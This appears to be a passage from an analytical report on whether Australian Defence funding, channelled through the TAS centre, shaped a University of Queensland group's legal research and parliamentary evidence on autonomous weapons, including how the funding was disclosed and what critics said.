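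Liivoja's testimony on 1 March suited Defence much better. He said that existing international humanitarian law was a "sufficient foundational basis" for dealing with AI, and that its rules could in principle cover any new technology, though many might need fresh interpretation.

He also said that when an autonomous system breaks the law, the state that chose to use it is responsible even if no person is criminally liable. Criminal liability usually requires intent and knowledge, and there may be no person who had both if the system acted with some autonomy.

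Sanders, who appeared in a private capacity, focused on testing. She said every capability a military uses in targeting needs independent assurance before anyone relies on it, and that commanders need training in its limits.

Defence's position was close to Liivoja's. It told the subcommittee that existing international law regulates autonomous weapons, and that Defence reviews new weapons under Article 36 and won't deploy any it can't use lawfully.

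The Australian Human Rights Commission took the opposite view. It devoted all 38 pages of its submission to the problems with Australia's approach, according to The Strategist's *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law*. The commission argued that lethal autonomous weapons are unlikely ever to comply with humanitarian law. The law's proportionality rule requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which the commission said AI arguably can't do because it doesn't understand the value of human life.

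The Australian Human Rights Commission thought that Australia relied too heavily on legal reviews. According to the Parliament of Australia, the commission pointed out that nothing compels a state to conduct a review or disclose the result. The commission's *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024) calls reviews an important safeguard with shortcomings when a country relies on them alone.

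The commission's point about reviews is stronger than its point about proportionality, because a commander can sometimes judge proportionality before launching a weapon rather than leaving it to the machine. Liivoja's answer on responsibility is also incomplete. Holding the state responsible may get victims compensation, but it doesn't identify anyone a court could punish.

The subcommittee sided with Defence and Liivoja. It said the evidence had persuaded it that existing law was adequate and that state responsibility would still apply where no individual was responsible. It "strongly urges" Defence to keep meeting its legal review obligations. Its closing comments on AI don't address the group's complaints about confused policy and public consultation, so in effect it accepted only the part of the group's evidence that suited Defence.

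The submission shows that the researchers were willing to criticise Defence publicly while it was funding the programme. But they criticised how Defence ran its policy and did not question whether it should have autonomous weapons. A supporter of the technology could have made the same complaint, because a clear policy would make the weapons easier to use.

Liivoja's agreement with Defence doesn't prove that the money influenced him. A lawyer without defence funding could reach the same view, since the main rules of humanitarian law aren't limited to particular technologies. The TAS centre may also have chosen researchers whose views it already found acceptable, in which case their views would match the funder's without the money having changed them.

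### Liivoja's views over time

Comparing Liivoja's views before, during and after the grant would help show whether the funding affected them, but no known statement by him about autonomous weapons dates from before 2019. Even an earlier statement might reflect Defence's influence, since his research ties with Defence go back to at least 2015.

The earliest evidence is from the programme's launch, when Liivoja said that autonomy could improve compliance with the law. He made a fuller case for the technology during the grant. In *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, a policy brief on their 2021 book chapter, he and Jevglevskaja complained that the UN talks had neglected the possible benefits of autonomous weapons.

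Jevglevskaja and Liivoja pointed out that people had once defended chemical weapons as humane because gas killed a relatively low proportion of those it injured. Others had argued that banning cluster munitions would cause more suffering. Both sides in the debate on autonomous weapons were also making humanitarian arguments, but the UN group's reports described the risks in detail and barely mentioned benefits such as greater accuracy. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja also wanted states to assess the risks carefully, but added that the benefits might sometimes be so great that using an autonomous weapon would be a legal or ethical duty.

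They were right that regulators need to consider both harms and benefits, but they applied an uneven standard. They said that people could only speculate about harms from weapons that don't exist yet, but could project benefits from existing systems with some autonomy. Those systems could also provide evidence about harms. The historical examples they cited offer little support either, because most states went on to ban chemical weapons and many banned cluster munitions.

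Since the grant ended, Liivoja has written more about the limits of reviews and how to draft new rules. The title of his July 2026 article with Goussac calls reviews insufficient, and the Human Rights Commission had said much the same in 2024.

Liivoja's 2026 paper on predictability examines a proposed requirement that autonomous weapons be "adequately predictable", which states have repeatedly discussed at the UN talks without agreeing on it. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he supports theiдea in part because it has a basis in existing humanitarian law and technical experts can assess predictability. He also sees problems with it, since the term is open-ended, criteria are hard to set in advance, and militaries want to be unpredictable to their enemies. He concludes that any future instrument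 should spell out what predictability requires.

The new paper is more useful to someone drafting a treaty than the 2021 brief was, but it doesn't reverse Liivoja's position. He had argued before the grant ended that states would need reviews as well as any new rules they agreed on. The paper sets out what a future instrument should contain without arguing that states should adopt one. Its publication in the *Australian Army Journal* also shows that he still writes for military readers.

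His views didn't change sharply when the programme's money stopped, which is some evidence that he wasn't just saying what the funder wanted to hear. The evidence is weak because he kept working with government after June 2024, including on the Geneva meeting in 2025.

### How sponsors can influence research

A sponsor can affect findings without telling anyone what to write. The best measurements of this effect come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often, and the usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. This is a good reason to take possible influence seriously, but the figure can't be applied to law. A drug company is trying to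 sell the product being tested, while Defence was paying for legal analysis, which has no trial result to compare with the conclusion. No similar measurement for defence-funded legal research has been found.

The terms of the funding contract would be more direct evidence. No agreement between the TAS centre and UQ has turned up publicly, so it is unclear whether the centre could read papers before publication, ask for changes or delay them. A right to comment on drafts would limit the group's independence much less than a right to block them. The articles on liability suggest that the centre either had no veto or chose not to use one on them. They can't show whether anyone dropped an idea because the funder might dislike it.

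### What readers could learn about the money

UQ and the researchers didn't hide the funding, but whether readers found out about it depended on where they looked.

| Where | What it says about the funding |
|---|---|
| Massingham's author page at the Lowy Institute | The group receives Australian Government money through the TAS centre |
| Liivoja's UQ profile | The TAS centre funded the ethics and law programme |
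| Athena AI case study | Acknowledges government funding through the TAS centre |
| The group's home page | Shows the centre's logo under "Partners" |
| Jevglevskaja and Liivoja's policy brief | Mentions "any funding body" but names none |
| Podcast notice | Names no funder |
| 2024 submission to Parliament | Unclear |

The notice on Massingham's page is the best of these because it names both the original source of the money and the company that passed it on. The disclaimer in the Jevglevskaja and Liivoja brief is much less useful because it doesn't name the funder. Readers learn that the authors' views may differ from a funding body's, but not that Defence was paying for Liivoja's programme on the same subject.

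The omission matters more on the podcast. The guests on the Law and the Future of War episode *Regulation of novel technology* were Simon Ng, the TAS centre's chief scientist, and Clare East, its manager of law, regulation and assurance. The episode notes list their employer, but the podcast's usual disclaimer doesn't mention that the centre was funding the group.

Knowing who funded the group would have been especially helpful at the parliamentary inquiry, where the subcommittee considered Liivoja's evidence while choosing between Defence's view and the Human Rights Commission's. The Parliament of Australia chapter introduces him as the group's research lead but doesn't mention the Defence funding. The subcommittee members may have known about it, since the programme wasn't secret, but anyone reading the chapter would assume he was an academic with no financial link to Defence.

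### Did the work make Defence's plans look respectable?

Most of the public criticism was about whether defence funding affected the research group's independence. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Computerworld in 2019 that her group was "shocked" by the ethics and law programme. She said the investment implied that the government believed it could program ethics and the laws of war into machines, which many AI experts thought would never be possible. She called the research "doomed".

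Galliott's account of the programme partly answers her. He said ethicists and lawyers would work with engineers during design, and a human would remain the final moral and legal judge in war. But he also said the human would be "very distant from any effect" when a system operated autonomously, which was close to what worried the campaigners.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW, said he was "severely disappointed" in his university for putting so much money into this part of the problem. He feared that autonomous weapons would spread through the black market and that terrorists would use them, because the weapons would carry out any order.

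Galliott didn't address Walsh's point about the money. He dismissed the backlash in general as coming from "a very small subset of people who are absolute pacifist peaceniks". He also said it was easy to criticise and do nothing, and that getting involved could be the braver choice.

The first part of that reply was unfair to Walsh, who had led 122 AI experts in an open letter opposing weapons that remove meaningful human control, not all weapons. Opposition to such weapons wasn't small, either. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll, 59% of Australians surveyed opposed using lethal autonomous weapons and 15% supported it, although the poll didn't ask about research into their ethics.

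Neither critic singled out the UQ group. Wareham objected to the whole programme and what it implied about the government, while Walsh criticised his own university. Wareham's criticism also doesn't apply to most of the group's work, which is about what the law requires of people and states, not how to turn it into code. The Athena AI case study is closer to the kind of work she criticised.

Walsh returned to the subject in 2020, saying in SBS's *Killer robots a 'grave threat to humanity'* that it was unhelpful for Australia to suggest the weapons might have humanitarian benefits. Australia had made that argument at the UN talks in March 2019, the month UQ announced the programme, so the argument can't have come from the programme's research, though the research could still have made it more convincing. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja later made a similar case as academics, in a brief that carried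 UQ's name but not Defence's.

SafeGround's *Australia out of the loop* (Caldwell 2020) made the harshest criticism, calling the programme the "most worrying initiative" connected with the TAS centre. Caldwell saw it as an attempt by Defence to support its claim that a ban was premature. She also wrote that law and psychology departments, as well as engineers, were helping to advance the technology. Her chapters on Defence and universities name UQ but not the group.

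Caldwell was more positive about another of the centre's projects, a system to advise operators on the legal and ethical side of an attack. She thought that systems that assist human decisions could be good. The project was very probably an early version of Athena AI, since she lists the same two small firms among the centre's project leaders. So she objected more to the programme that paid for legal and ethical research than to a tool that soldiers might use in an attack. This makes sense if the main worry is that research could make weapons seem respectable, because a decision aid leaves a person in charge, while the programme might help Defence justify weapons that operate without human control.

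Her report also received some of its funding from an organisation with a stake in the outcome, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She considered Defence's ethics work "hollow" until Defence ruled out fully autonomous weapons, a standard that no legal research for Defence could meet. If lawyers had followed her advice, Defence could have kept developing the technology with less outside scrutiny.

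In SafeGround's broader 2025 report, Stanley wrote that defence funding creates "powerful incentives" and shapes research priorities, and listed the TAS centre among the main channels for the money. The report does not mention UQ or the group and contains no evidence about legal research. Stanley proposed that universities set up ethics panels for defence research, with academic, legal and public members. A panel like that would have been most useful for work on products such as Athena AI.

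Still, the concern about respectability has a good deal of support. Liivoja told the University of Queensland that the group's work is partly meant to help people trust Defence with the technology. That trust is deserved if Defence's legal reviews work, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do. The group also helped to write up expert meetings that Australia used in its diplomacy at the UN.

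A later Australian parliamentary inquiry held hearings in November 2025. In *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, the committee said it was satisfied that the Defence Force was complying with its legal obligations, even though it had received "limited evidence" of how. It did recommend that the government make sure its rules on Defence's use of autonomous systems are fit for purpose. The chapter quotes no evidence from the group, so the group can't be blamed for the committee's conclusion, but a footnote cites McFarland's paper on human involvement in attacks.

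The same chapter contains a sign that the group also influenced Defence. RAND Australia, a research organisation, told the inquiry that the Defence Force had revised its guide to legal reviews and added a "functional review" for new technologies. Copeland had argued for reviews based on a weapon's functions, so he may have contributed to the change. If he did, the group's members helped improve the safeguard, but they are also less detached when they tell Parliament or other countries how well it works.
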